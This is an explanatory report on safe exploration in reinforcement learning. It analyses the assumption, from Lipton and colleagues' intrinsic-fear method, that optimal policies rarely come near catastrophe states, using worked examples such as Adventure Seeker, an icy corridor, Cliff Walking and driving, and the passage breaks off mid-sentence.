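# Safe exploration when optimal behaviour is assumed to stay away from catastrophe

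## What the assumption claims and what it was for

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings has to try actions to find out what they do, but some errors are irreversible, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Safe exploration is the problem of learning without making such errors. One approach assumes, before any learning takes place, that an agent behaving as well as possible would hardly ever come within a few steps of a catastrophe. If this is true, a designer can discourage the agent from entering a whole region around the catastrophe and lose little reward. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016) builds a training method on this assumption, and its last revision, from March 2018, states it as Definition 2.1. This report calls it the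 distance assumption.

### Basic terms

In reinforcement learning, at each step of a task, an agent observes its current situation, the *state* s, and picks an *action* a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a numerical *reward* r. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The agent aims for a high *discounted return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An *optimal policy* π∗ has the highest possible expected return.

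*Q-learning* estimates Q(s, a), the return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. After each step, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards a target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A table can hold the estimates for a small problem, but a large one requires a neural network, called a *deep Q-network* (DQN). Successive states resemble each other, which makes them poor training data, so a DQN learns from a *replay buffer*. The buffer stores the last N steps, and the algorithm samples from it uniformly at random (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

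An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate (the *greedy* action) would never learn about actions it underrates. A DQN therefore explores by taking a random action with some small probability. This probability is usually written ε, but Lipton and colleagues also use ε for another quantity that matters far more here, so below, ε refers only to that quantity.

### How a DQN forgets a catastrophe

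Lipton and colleagues wanted to fix a failure in which a DQN learns to avoid a catastrophe, keeps training, and then goes back to it. Their simplest demonstration is a toy problem called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each step moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward equals the position, so it is larger higher up the hill. The player falls off beyond 1.0 or below 0, and either fall ends the episode. The solution is to move right below a threshold position and left above it. A DQN quickly finds something close to this policy. With more training, however, it alternates between the threshold policy and one that moves right from everywhere, over the edge. Over repeated runs, the rate of falls settled at a constant level that further training did not reduce. The same thing happened on Cart-Pole,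 a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, where a DQN typically went through 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes.

Their explanation is a loop between the policy and its own data:

1. The network trains on experience that includes catastrophes, and the agent arrives at a safe policy.
2. The safe policy generates new experience with almost no catastrophes in it.
3. The network trains on the new experience, its estimates near the catastrophe drift, and at some point the greedy action leads there again.

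The drift comes from using a network in place of a table. A table has a separate entry for each state, and an entry keeps its value when the agent stops visiting that state. A network uses the same weights for all states, so an update for common states also changes the estimates for rare ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic" refers to the severity of the forgetting and not to catastrophe states. Storing all past experience instead of a recent window does not solve the problem, because the share of old catastrophes in the training examples shrinks towards zero as safe steps accumulate.

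Forgetting can occur within a single task, although researchers mostly study it in agents that learn several tasks in a row. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) explains that the data changes as the policy changes, so what the agent has to learn keeps shifting even when the task is fixed. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) cites earlier work on "policy churn", in which a few updates can change the greedy action over a large part of the input space. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports that a DQN playing the Atari game Breakout may average over 400 points and then, after another long stretch of training, only about 200, despite its replay buffer.

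*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the role of stored data with an experiment on automated parking. Three algorithms learned to park in one kind of space and then switched to another. SAC, which learns from a replay buffer, kept its old skill as long as enough old samples remained in the buffer. PPO, which learns only from fresh experience, lost much of its old skill after the switch, as did the third algorithm, Drama. The experiment tested switching tasks rather than avoiding catastrophes, but its results fit the account above. There is no general remedy yet. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a technique that limits changes to the weights most important for earlier tasks reduced forgetting but did not stop it.

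### Why a large negative reward does not help

Falling off the hill in Adventure Seeker brings a return of 0. Changing that to a penalty of minus a thousand would affect training only while the buffer held steps on which a catastrophe occurred. During that time, the penalty would push the estimates down hard. Once newer steps had replaced those, no training target would contain the penalty, and its size would make no difference to what the network learned next. A larger penalty may delay the relapse, since the estimates have further to drift, but it does not keep examples of catastrophe in the buffer.

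In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) independently tested the remedy. They declared certain events in Atari games catastrophic, such as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong. A human overseer at first blocked every catastrophic action. After that nobody blocked the agent, but the penalty for each catastrophe exceeded the most it could earn in a whole episode, by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner. The agents still never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong the rate fell to a low level but stayed above zero. Saunders and colleagues traced this to the agent forgetting how bad a catastrophe was and having to cause one every so often to relearn it.

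Their Pong agent used A3C, which has no replay buffer, so a short buffer cannot be the only cause of the problem. Lipton and colleagues came to a similar view after finding that a DQN variant that learns the value of the policy it is following did not remove the problem on their toy tasks. A simpler obstacle is that DQN implementations often clip every reward to +1 or −1 to keep training stable. Saunders and colleagues did this in Space Invaders, so they could not set a penalty larger than the return.

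If the agent lacks reminders of failure, one could supply them on purpose. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that kept crashing after hundreds of millions of training steps, with forgetting as the suspected cause. The remedy was to save the starting conditions of episodes that ended badly and occasionally restart from them. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve. The method also causes extra crashes, which is acceptable only in simulation. Lipton and colleagues tried a milder form, in which the DQN samples stored failures more often than other memories, and report that it did no better than the plain DQN.

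### Definition 2.1

There are two older approaches to safety. A designer can change the objective so that the agent guards against the worst case or against highly variable returns. This requires no prior knowledge, but it changes the agent's aims everywhere, including in states nobody is worried about. The designer can instead restrict the agent to policies already known to be safe, but this often requires more knowledge than anyone has. The distance assumption is meant to let the designer use only a little prior knowledge and change the rewards only near a catastrophe.

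Let S be the set of all states and C the subset of catastrophe states, the ones the designer wants the agent never to enter. For a state s and a catastrophe c, let d(s, c) be the length of the shortest sequence of transitions that leads from s to c. The designer picks a radius k. The danger zone is then

D = { s ∈ S : d(s, c) < k for some c ∈ C }.

Under Definition 2.1, every state in a set D is a danger state if we know in advance that an agent following an optimal policy π∗ "rarely encounters" them.

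The definition relies on a way to tell which states belong to C. Lipton and colleagues require a catastrophe detector, such as an impact sensor in a car, that signals when the agent has just entered a catastrophe state but not before. They do not require a list of these states in advance.

Distance is a count of transitions, not a measure of metres or the severity of the harm, and the time it represents depends on how long a step lasts. Because d is the length of the shortest sequence of transitions to a catastrophe, it describes what could happen from a state, however unlikely that is under the agent's current policy. Earlier, the paper uses a looser notion of danger as the likelihood of reaching a catastrophe within a few steps, which, unlike d, changes with the policy.

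The remaining claim, the distance assumption proper, is that π∗ rarely enters D. This concerns only an optimal policy, so a learner may still enter the danger zone often during training. The assumption can also be false. Lipton and colleagues mention problems in which a single action, from any state, can bring about a catastrophe. Every state outside C is then one transition from catastrophe, so for any k above 1 the danger zone is the entire state space and an optimal policy is always in it.

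"Rarely" needs a number. The visit rate ε is the share of time that an optimal policy spends in the danger zone:

ε = the long-run fraction of steps t at which sₜ ∈ D, when the agent follows π∗.

A visit rate of 0 means never, and 0.02 means one step in fifty. Definition 2.1 sets no threshold. The quantity does not appear until the paper's first theorem, which bounds how much reward can be lost by penalizing danger states. Increasing the radius k adds states to D and removes none, so ε can only stay the same or rise. The assumption may well hold for a car at a radius of two steps and fail at fifty, so it means very little unless k is specified.

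### Two versions of the claim

In the May 2017 version of their paper, Lipton and colleagues claimed that there are good policies that never come within a few steps of a catastrophe. For example, a self-driving car should never be one split-second decision away from killing someone. They conceded that this may not hold in general, because in some environments the greatest reward lies right next to a catastrophe. In the 2018 version, they claimed instead that the optimal policy rarely or never enters the danger zone.

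The earlier text gives the example of a robot barber that earns more reward the closer it shaves, with catastrophe just past the best possible shave. A policy that keeps a little further from the skin gives a decent result and never comes near an injury, so the 2017 claim is true of the barber, but the 2018 claim is false because the optimal policy shaves right at the edge of catastrophe.

An optimal policy that never enters the danger zone is itself a good policy that never enters it. The 2018 claim with ε = 0 therefore implies the 2017 claim, but the barber example shows that the reverse does not follow. If we assume only that an optimal policy rarely enters the danger zone, the implication fails. Suppose the danger zone is a narrow bridge that the agent must cross once to reach anything of value. An optimal policy spends a tiny share of its time on the bridge, but every policy that never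 crosses does badly.

For most purposes the 2018 claim is still the stronger of the two, because it implies that almost nothing worth having lies close to a catastrophe. It is also harder to verify. One careful driver who never has a near miss can show that a good policy can keep its distance, but such an example can't establish what the best possible policy would do, because people may never have seen that policy in action.

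### How much the designer has to know

Besides the assumption itself, a designer might have one of three levels of knowledge about danger. The lowest is the ability to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, which the detector provides. The next is knowledge of the radius, a single number k that is large enough that the agent can still turn back at the border of the danger zone, and small enough that the zone does not contain the states the agent needs. The highest is knowledge of the distance at every state, which amounts to a map of the danger zone.

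Lipton and colleagues assume the detector and the radius, but not the map. They chose the radius partly by experiment, using 5 steps in Adventure Seeker and settling on 20 in Cart-Pole after a shorter radius gave unreliable results. Such tuning is harmless on a toy problem, but on a physical system each failed setting would cause real catastrophes.

If the distance to catastrophe were known at every state, a designer could penalise the danger zone before the agent took its first step. Without that knowledge, the agent has to infer where the zone lies from the states that led up to its past catastrophes. In the original method, a separate classifier called the fear model learns to do this. Saunders and colleagues observe that an agent learning purely from experience will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Lipton and colleagues accept this limit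 and ask whether an agent can learn from a small number of catastrophes, and whether it can then stop repeating them.

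## Defining a catastrophe and measuring the distance to it

Definition 2.1 lets the designer choose which states belong to C and how to measure the distance from a state to C. Both choices affect whether the distance assumption is true. If the designer counts too many events as catastrophes, or measures distance in a way that puts every state close to a catastrophe, an optimal policy will spend all its time in the danger zone. If the measure puts states too far from catastrophe, the danger zone may contain only states from which the agent can no longer avoid catastrophe.

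### What counts as a catastrophe

The most direct option is to label certain states as catastrophes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) have an engineer choose these states, which might include a car driving on the wrong side of the road or a spike in a patient's blood glucose. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) take the labels from signals the environment already provides, such as the end of an episode or a cost.

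A state labelled catastrophic need not be irreversible. Lipton and colleagues labelled every lost life in three Atari games as a catastrophe, although the agent has three lives and play continues after the first two losses. The labels can also cover so many states that the agent cannot avoid them indefinitely. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) look for a set of states in which an agent can remain forever without failing. If only the empty set qualifies, they advise the designer to reconsider the labels.

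A second option is to set a threshold on the reward. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold τ. Lipton and colleagues describe this as a threshold on the return, but the definition uses the reward of a single transition. A return adds up many rewards, so a long run of mediocre steps could push it below the threshold without any single step being catastrophic, leaving no specific state to avoid. A threshold on a single reward does identify states to avoid, at least when the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. In that case, setting the threshold is equivalent to labelling states.

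Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety by whether the agent can return to a home state, so they need no labels for harm. They call an environment *ergodic* if a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so that the agent can eventually undo any mistake. Most physical systems aren't ergodic. A crashed helicopter can't take off again, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift is stuck there. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if, when someone stops it at a random time, some return policy gets the agent back to the home state with probability at least δ. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) applies a similar test to agents that learn without resets. It estimates how likely the agent is to get back to one of its initial states, and a safety layer takes over when the estimate is too low.

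The way-back criterion can miss events that are labelled catastrophes, and it can also count harmless events as catastrophes. A car that hits a pedestrian can still drive home afterwards, so the collision doesn't meet the criterion. A robot that rolls down a ramp to its final parking place does meet it, because the robot can't get back up, even though nothing bad has happened.

The way-back criterion also faces a formal obstacle to its use in Definition 2.1. Lipton and colleagues summarise it as a property of states, but Moldovan and Abbeel argue that safety belongs to policies. In their example, a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state but differ in what they do there and how often. If an action has a 1% chance of breaking the robot, a policy that takes it once keeps a way back with probability 0.99, while one that takes it 300 times keeps a way back with probability about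 0.05. No set C of states captures this difference, so the distance assumption needs labelled states or an equivalent reward threshold.

### States that are already doomed

Thomas and colleagues call a state *irrecoverable* if it is outside the set of catastrophic states C but every sequence of actions from it eventually enters C. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop in time.

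Such states can have high rewards. Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simplified gas turbine whose state consists of the fuel level f and the "humming" h in the combustion chamber, which damages the turbine if too strong. The agent can change f by 0.05 per step. Humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level, so it grows whenever f is above one half (a minimum of f/5 also applies, but has no effect in this example). The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and a reward below −1 is fatal. At f = 0.9 and h = 1, the reward is about 3.2, nearly three times the average of 1.17 under the optimal policy. But even if the agent cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming rises to 1.7, 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 8.9, and on the sixth step the reward is −1.65. Cutting the fuel more slowly only gives the humming more time to grow, so the agent cannot avoid a fatal reward from this state.

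Tan and colleagues add a time limit to the definition by calling a state *k-irrecoverable* if the agent is certain to enter C within k steps regardless of its actions. They assume that a single finite k is large enough for all irrecoverable states. The smallest such k is the failure delay H\*. Thomas and colleagues make the same assumption, to rule out states from which failure is certain but can take arbitrarily long. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) similarly assumes that an episode ends within a fixed number of steps after the agent reaches a state from which failure is certain.

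In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a finite H\* always exists. An agent can visit each doomed state at most once, because if it could return to one without failing, it could repeat that loop forever and the state would not be doomed. H\* therefore can't exceed the number of doomed states. But this number may be enormous, and the argument doesn't apply to continuous states.

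Researchers use several names for almost the same idea. Hans and colleagues use *supercritical*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) use *unviable* in *Viability of Future Actions*, and *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses *dead-end*. No treatment leads out of a dead-end. The 2021 paper also uses *rescue state* for a state from which a good outcome is reachable with probability one, though a wrong treatment can take a patient out of it.

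The meaning of "safe" varies more between papers. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) call every state outside the failure set safe. This includes the state of a car on a slope that its engine is too weak to climb back up, which Thomas and colleagues would call unsafe.

The definitions differ once chance is involved. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens. If random disturbances can be any size, no such guarantee is possible and every state is supercritical. Eisele and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a time limit and a tolerance: a state is viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a similar test of whether a backup policy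 can recover from a state with high probability over a limited horizon. In its cart-pole illustration, two runs start within the permitted limits, but the backup policy brings only one of them back to a region where it can keep control.

### Five measures of closeness

Definition 2.1 measures the distance to a catastrophe as the fewest transitions needed to reach it, however improbable they are. In Adventure Seeker, the paper's first example, the noise in each step is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01. From the middle of the hill, a player moving right would need a random push of 0.49, or 49 standard deviations, to go over the edge in one step. The probability is below 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰, but it isn't zero because a Gaussian variable can take any value, so the distance is 1 there and everywhere else on the hill. Read literally, Definition 2.1 with any radius above 1 makes the whole hill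 a danger zone, and the distance assumption fails.

A fully connected environment, in which every state leads directly to every other, has the same problem. Lipton and colleagues reply that physical environments are not like this, because a parked car can't be underwater one second later.

**Smallest mean passage time.** For random environments, a footnote in the original paper replaces the count with the minimum mean passing time. The natural reading is the average number of steps to a catastrophe if the agent tries to get there as quickly as possible:

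m(s) = min over π of E[ T | s₀ = s, π ],

where T is the first step at which the agent is in C. From the middle of the Adventure Seeker hill this is about 50 steps, and a radius of 5 marks only roughly the last 0.04 at either edge, which is much closer to what the designer wants. It doesn't help in a fully connected environment where the agent can choose the fatal transition, since m(s) is then 1 everywhere.

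An average can also hide an immediate danger. Suppose every action in some state has a 50% chance of killing the agent at once and otherwise takes it somewhere permanently safe. Half the time the agent never reaches a catastrophe, so the mean passage time is infinite and the state counts as infinitely far from harm. A second problem arises because the footnote also refers to the time between two individual states. If a step leads to one of two fatal crashes with equal probability, the mean time to each crash is infinite, even though a crash is certain. Measuring the time to the whole set C, as in the formula above, fixes the second problem but not the first.

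**Probability within k steps.** One can instead fix a policy π and ask how likely it is to cause a catastrophe soon:

p(s) = P( the agent enters C within k steps | s₀ = s, π ).

The fear model in the original method estimates this, so the method learns a different quantity from the one in its definition. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a related test for robots, which treats an action as risky if the constraint violation over the next H steps under the robot's task policy exceeds a threshold. Mani and colleagues use a more detailed model, which estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe state in exactly one step, exactly two steps and so on. The remaining probability is that of staying safe throughout the horizon.

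The coin toss now counts as dangerous, and an improbable jump in Adventure Seeker hardly counts. But how dangerous a state is depends on the agent's policy. A narrow ledge is dangerous under a clumsy policy but not under a careful one, so the set of dangerous states changes as the agent learns.

Using the optimal policy π∗ as the fixed policy would make the distance assumption nearly trivial. If π∗ never causes a catastrophe, every state it visits has zero probability of catastrophe under π∗, so it avoids the danger zone by definition. The robot barber that shaves right at the edge of injury would satisfy the assumption. The measure has to include mistakes that π∗ would not make if the assumption is to require any distance from catastrophe.

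**Steps until an unavoidable catastrophe.** The distance from an irrecoverable state to catastrophe can be measured by the smallest k for which the state is k-irrecoverable. This k is the longest the agent can postpone the catastrophe, whereas the fewest transitions to it measure how soon it could happen. For example, a car that can no longer avoid a crash will crash sooner if it accelerates than if it brakes.

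This number is undefined for states that the agent can still leave safely, so it does not distinguish a car one metre before the point of no return from a car in its garage. A large value is also easy to misread. If a one-way track leads to a cliff after 200 steps, an agent that has just entered it is 200 transitions from catastrophe. Its mean passage time is also 200, and its probability of falling within the next 20 steps is zero. With a radius of 20, all three measures class the agent as safe for the next 179 steps, although it could not avoid the cliff after the first step. Only checking whether the state is irrecoverable classes the agent correctly throughout.

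**Distance in space or features.** Mani and colleagues use a small grid world representing an island, and measure danger by the Manhattan distance to the nearest water cell (the number of cells across plus the number up or down). This works because the agent moves one cell at a time and has no momentum. Two cars ten metres from a pedestrian are equally close in space, but one may be crawling and the other unable to stop. Distance can also overstate danger, since a cell beside the water is harmless if a wall keeps the agent from getting through. Measuring distance by how similar observations look is riskier still, because camera images of a red and a green traffic light differ in only a few pixels.

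### An icy corridor

A corridor has positions 0 to 10, with a catastrophe at 0. Positions 3 to 10 are dry, and there the agent moves one position left or right at each step (moving right at 10 leaves it in place). Positions 1 and 2 are icy, and there the agent slides one position towards 0 at each step, whatever it does. Both icy positions are therefore irrecoverable, and the failure delay H\* is 2.

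The measures come out as follows for position 2 on the ice, position 3 at its edge and position 6 further away.

| Measure | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest transitions | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Smallest mean passage time | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Smallest mean passage time if half of all moves on dry floor fail | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Probability of catastrophe within 6 steps, moving at random | 1 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
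| Probability of catastrophe within 6 steps, always moving right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps until an unavoidable catastrophe | 2 | none | none |
| Distance in positions | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Under random movement, the probability of reaching 0 within six steps can be found by counting the routes that do so. From position 3, the agent steps onto the ice immediately with probability 1/2 and reaches 0 on the third step. It can also go right once and then left twice, with probability 1/8, and reach 0 on the fifth step. Any other route takes more than six steps, so the total is 5/8. From position 6, the only route is four moves left in a row, with probability 1/16. In the format of Mani and colleagues, position 3 has a probability of 0.5 at three steps, 0.125 at five and 0.375 of staying safe.

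Three rows agree because this corridor is deterministic and every step covers one position. If half the moves on dry floor fail and leave the agent in place, the mean passage time rises to 4 from position 3 and to 10 from position 6, while the fewest transitions stay the same. A wall between positions 2 and 3 would make the fewest transitions from position 3 infinite, but the distance in positions would still be 3.

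A danger zone with a radius of k = 3 contains the states at a distance below 3, which are the catastrophe itself (0) and the two doomed positions (1 and 2). Every entry into this zone ends in a catastrophe, so the agent never gets to experience danger and turn back. A radius of 4 adds position 3, where a step to the right still saves the agent. Lipton and colleagues found the same problem with a short radius in Cart-Pole, where it marked only states in which it was too late to correct course.

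The corridor is an instance of a general rule for deterministic environments. An irrecoverable state is at most H\* transitions from a catastrophe, and a state where the agent can still choose between escaping and entering an irrecoverable state is at most H\* + 1 away. The danger zone contains only states whose distance from a catastrophe is strictly less than the radius k, so k = H\* + 2 is enough to include all of these states.

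However, a larger radius makes the distance assumption harder to satisfy. If the only reward in the corridor is at position 3, no radius both satisfies the assumption and gives a useful warning. An optimal agent steps back and forth between positions 3 and 4 and never touches the ice. With a radius of 3, its visit rate is 0 and the assumption holds, but the zone gives no useful warning. With a radius of 4, the zone gives a warning, but the agent spends half its time there, so the assumption is false.

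### What the designer has to know

To calculate the fewest transitions to a catastrophe, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. Calculating the mean passage time also requires knowing those probabilities and the fastest way to cause a catastrophe. Ordinary operating data may contain little information about the fastest way, because a sensible agent doesn't try to fail quickly.

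An agent can estimate the probability of a catastrophe within k steps from experience alone, given a catastrophe detector and a record of what happened after each state. The designer doesn't have to understand the environment, but the record has to contain catastrophes, and it reflects the behaviour of the policies that produced it. Mani and colleagues use data from more than the agent's latest policy so that the estimates don't overfit to one policy. With algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, they still discard the oldest data to keep the record relevant.

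Identifying the irrecoverable states requires knowledge of the dynamics, which Thomas and colleagues do not expect engineers to supply. They ask for the labelled catastrophe states and assume that a limit H\* exists. The designer may be able to estimate H\* without knowing which states are irrecoverable. For the car, H\* is the time needed to stop. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, this is 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps of a tenth of a second.

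Measuring distance in space requires a position sensor and the hazard's location, which are often the easiest things to get. It is harder to know whether closeness in space corresponds to closeness in time. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a method for simulated walking robots, requires a hand-designed distance and a recovery policy trained beforehand. If the designer leaves speed out of the distance, it won't distinguish a car that can stop in time from one that can't, however precise the sensor is.

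## Checking whether optimal behaviour stays away from catastrophe

Lipton and colleagues assume the designer already knows that the distance assumption holds, so their paper has no test for it. Whether an optimal policy stays away from a catastrophe depends on the problem's rewards and dynamics. In small problems, a short calculation shows whether it does. In larger ones, a designer can at least estimate the visit rate ε.

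### When distance pays

Suppose an agent can do the same job right beside a catastrophe or a little further away. Moving away costs it some reward g, but lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp. Let L be the return that a catastrophe destroys, including rewards the agent can no longer earn afterwards. An optimal policy then moves away when

Δp · L > g.

The left-hand side is a product, so it is zero whenever Δp is zero, however large L is. If every action has exactly the expected outcome, an agent can walk along an edge forever without falling, so it gains nothing by keeping its distance. It also gains nothing if the reward doesn't penalise the catastrophe, even when outcomes are noisy. The distance assumption therefore holds only if outcomes are noisy, the reward penalises the catastrophe, and there is little to gain near the edge (g is small).

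Even when the inequality holds, it shows only that keeping some distance from catastrophe is worthwhile. The best distance may still be smaller than the radius k.

### The cliff walk

Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* implements an example from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, and it is small enough to solve by hand. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of -1, except that stepping onto the cliff gives -100 and puts the agent back at the start.

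The shortest path goes up one row, along to the right and down again, which takes 13 moves. It enters ten cells that are one step from the cliff. The path one row higher takes 15 moves and enters none. With a radius of k = 2, the danger zone is the cliff, those ten cells and the start, which has the cliff on its right. The goal doesn't count, because the episode ends there. An agent on the shortest path makes 11 of its 13 moves from inside the danger zone, a visit rate of 0.85. On the higher path, only the start is in the danger zone, so the visit rate is 1/15, or about 0.07.

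In the standard version, moves always succeed, so the shortest path is optimal and the distance assumption is false. Using a fall penalty of a million instead of 100 would not change this, because an agent that takes the shortest path never falls.

A penalty on danger states does change the optimum. If each entry into one subtracts an extra λ, the return is −13 − 10λ on the shortest path and still −15 on the higher one. The higher path is better when 10λ > 2, so any penalty above 0.2 is enough. Paths that use both rows are worse than the higher path, because they also take 15 moves but enter some danger states.

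Noise can have the same effect without a penalty. Suppose that each move has a probability p of taking the agent one cell down, whichever direction it chose. Ten moves on the shortest path start directly above the cliff. A slip on one of these loses 100, plus an average of 6.5 for the moves needed to get back to where the agent slipped. For small p, the expected loss is about 10 × 106.5 × p = 1,065p. A slip on the higher path loses almost nothing, because the agent lands in the row below and can carry on from there. The higher path takes 2 extra moves, so the reward alone makes it the better path once 1,065p exceeds 2, which happens at p ≈ 0.19%.

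The penalty for a fall matters now that falls can happen. If the penalty were 10 instead of 100, the agent would lose 16.5 per slip, and the threshold would rise to 1.2%.

Exploration has the same effect as slipping. An agent that takes a random action on every tenth step moves down by accident on 2.5% of its steps, far above the threshold. Q-learning still settles on the shortest path, because its target assumes that the agent will choose the best action from the next step on. The agent therefore keeps falling off during training. Sarsa, an algorithm that learns the value of the policy it is following, settles on a longer path away from the edge. So an agent may have good reason to keep its distance while it explores, even if the distance assumption is false of the policy it should end up with.

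Noise can also push an agent into the danger zone. EnvPool's *toy text* describes a slippery cliff walk in which each action has a one-in-three chance of moving the agent in the intended direction and the same chance for each of the two perpendicular directions. An agent that tries to move up from the start therefore slips onto the cliff one time in three. The only safe way out is to keep moving left into the wall until the agent slips upwards, which takes three steps on average, all inside the danger zone.

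### The best height in Adventure Seeker

Adventure Seeker has noise and fatal edges at heights 0 and 1.0, but its reward equals the height, so it is highest next to the upper edge. The size of a move and the standard deviation of the noise are both 0.01. Each episode starts at a random height between 0.25 and 0.75. Under the best threshold policy, the player hovers around some height h.

Lipton and colleagues do not work out h. The estimate that follows is a rough original calculation, not a published result.

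1. Above h, each step has a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The probability that such a walk overshoots h by a distance x decays as exp(−2 · 0.01 · x / 0.01²) = exp(−200x). If the edge is x above h, the player falls with a probability of roughly q = exp(−200x) per step.
2. After a fall, the next episode starts at 0.5 on average. Climbing back takes about 46 moves and earns about 12 points less than hovering would have earned in that time, so L ≈ 12.
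3. Hovering higher by a tiny amount δ adds δ to the reward per step. It also raises the expected loss from falls by 200 · δ · q · L. The two balance when 200qL = 1, which means one fall in about 2,400 steps.
4. Solving exp(−200x) = 1/2,400 gives x ≈ 0.039, so h ≈ 0.96.

This maximises the average reward over many episodes. An agent might instead maximise the discounted return of a single episode. Lipton and colleagues give no discount factor for this game, but with γ = 0.99 the return from hovering is about h / (0.01 + q), which is greatest when q is about 0.00005 and h is near 0.95. The formula in the first step shows how fast the risk falls with distance but not its exact size. If the true risk is three times as large, both heights drop by only ln 3 / 200, or about 0.005.

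Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 5. Five moves of 0.01 put the border of the danger zone at 0.95, or at 0.96 if the distance must be strictly less than five moves, as in Definition 2.1. The best height is therefore at the border or just inside it. Noise leaves the player about 0.01 away from h on average, so an optimal player spends between a fifth and four fifths of its time in the danger zone. This makes the distance assumption false in Adventure Seeker, the game that Lipton and colleagues designed to show how an ordinary DQN keeps returning to a catastrophe.

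Increasing the penalty for a fall barely moves the optimal policy away from the edge. In the average-reward calculation x = ln(200L) / 200, so a penalty ten times as large lowers the best height by 0.012, or about one move. Lowering it from 0.96 to 0.90 would take a penalty more than 100,000 times as large. An optimal policy keeps just far enough from the edge to make noise harmless, so a designer who needs a wide danger zone cannot rely on a severe penalty to make the assumption true.

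Whether the distance assumption holds depends much more on the agent's objective than on the penalty. If the player maximises total reward before its first fall, with no discount and no time limit, surviving longer is worth more than any gain in height. The top and bottom are both fatal, so the player does best to hover almost exactly halfway up, and the assumption holds.

### Rewards that rise towards the edge

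The hill resembles the robot barber, which earns more reward the closer it shaves. Lipton and colleagues mention two similar cases, a vehicle that earns more reward by driving faster and a pot of gold near the edge of a cliff. In each case g is large, because an agent that stays far from catastrophe gives up what it earns reward for.

There is a general mathematical reason to expect the best permitted policy to lie at the edge of what is allowed. Suppose a designer forbids every policy that crosses some limit, and the best policy without this rule would cross it. Suppose also that the return is a concave function of whatever the agent controls, so that it has no local peaks other than the highest one. If the best permitted policy lay strictly inside the limit, no small change would improve it, so it would already be at the highest peak. But that peak is on the forbidden side, so the best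 permitted policy must lie exactly on the limit. For example, a lorry that earns more the more it carries does best when loaded to exactly the permitted weight.

Similarly, if a designer limits risk to one catastrophe per million steps and extra risk earns extra reward, the best policy takes as much risk as the limit allows.

A policy can operate at a limit without being close to a catastrophe if the designer set the limit with a margin. A lorry's permitted weight, for example, is normally well below the weight at which its axle breaks, so the best policy can load the lorry to the limit and still have a safety margin. But if the designer forbids only the catastrophe states themselves, there is no margin, and an agent whose reward rises towards the limit will operate right next to a catastrophe.

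### Does the assumption hold for driving?

Lipton and colleagues point out that a car can't run someone over within the next second if nobody is nearby, but on a city street somebody usually is. A car passing two metres from a pedestrian on the pavement would cover that gap in 0.9 seconds if it swerved with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². At ten steps per second, the pedestrian is nine transitions away from being hit. With a radius of 10, the danger zone therefore covers every street with people on the pavement. A car that has to get across town can't avoid those streets, so the distance assumption is false for harm that the car *could* cause within a second.

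The assumption is more plausible for harm that the car *could no longer prevent*. A car beside a pavement can keep going straight, and a careful driver is rarely unable to avert a collision by braking or steering. But this depends on what other people do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing to stop its neighbours from driving into it. The only way to rule this out is to stay in the parking lot. If other drivers can do anything, even a car following an optimal policy spends much of its time in situations where it could not prevent a crash.

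Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore limits what a driver has to expect from others. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the safe following distance is

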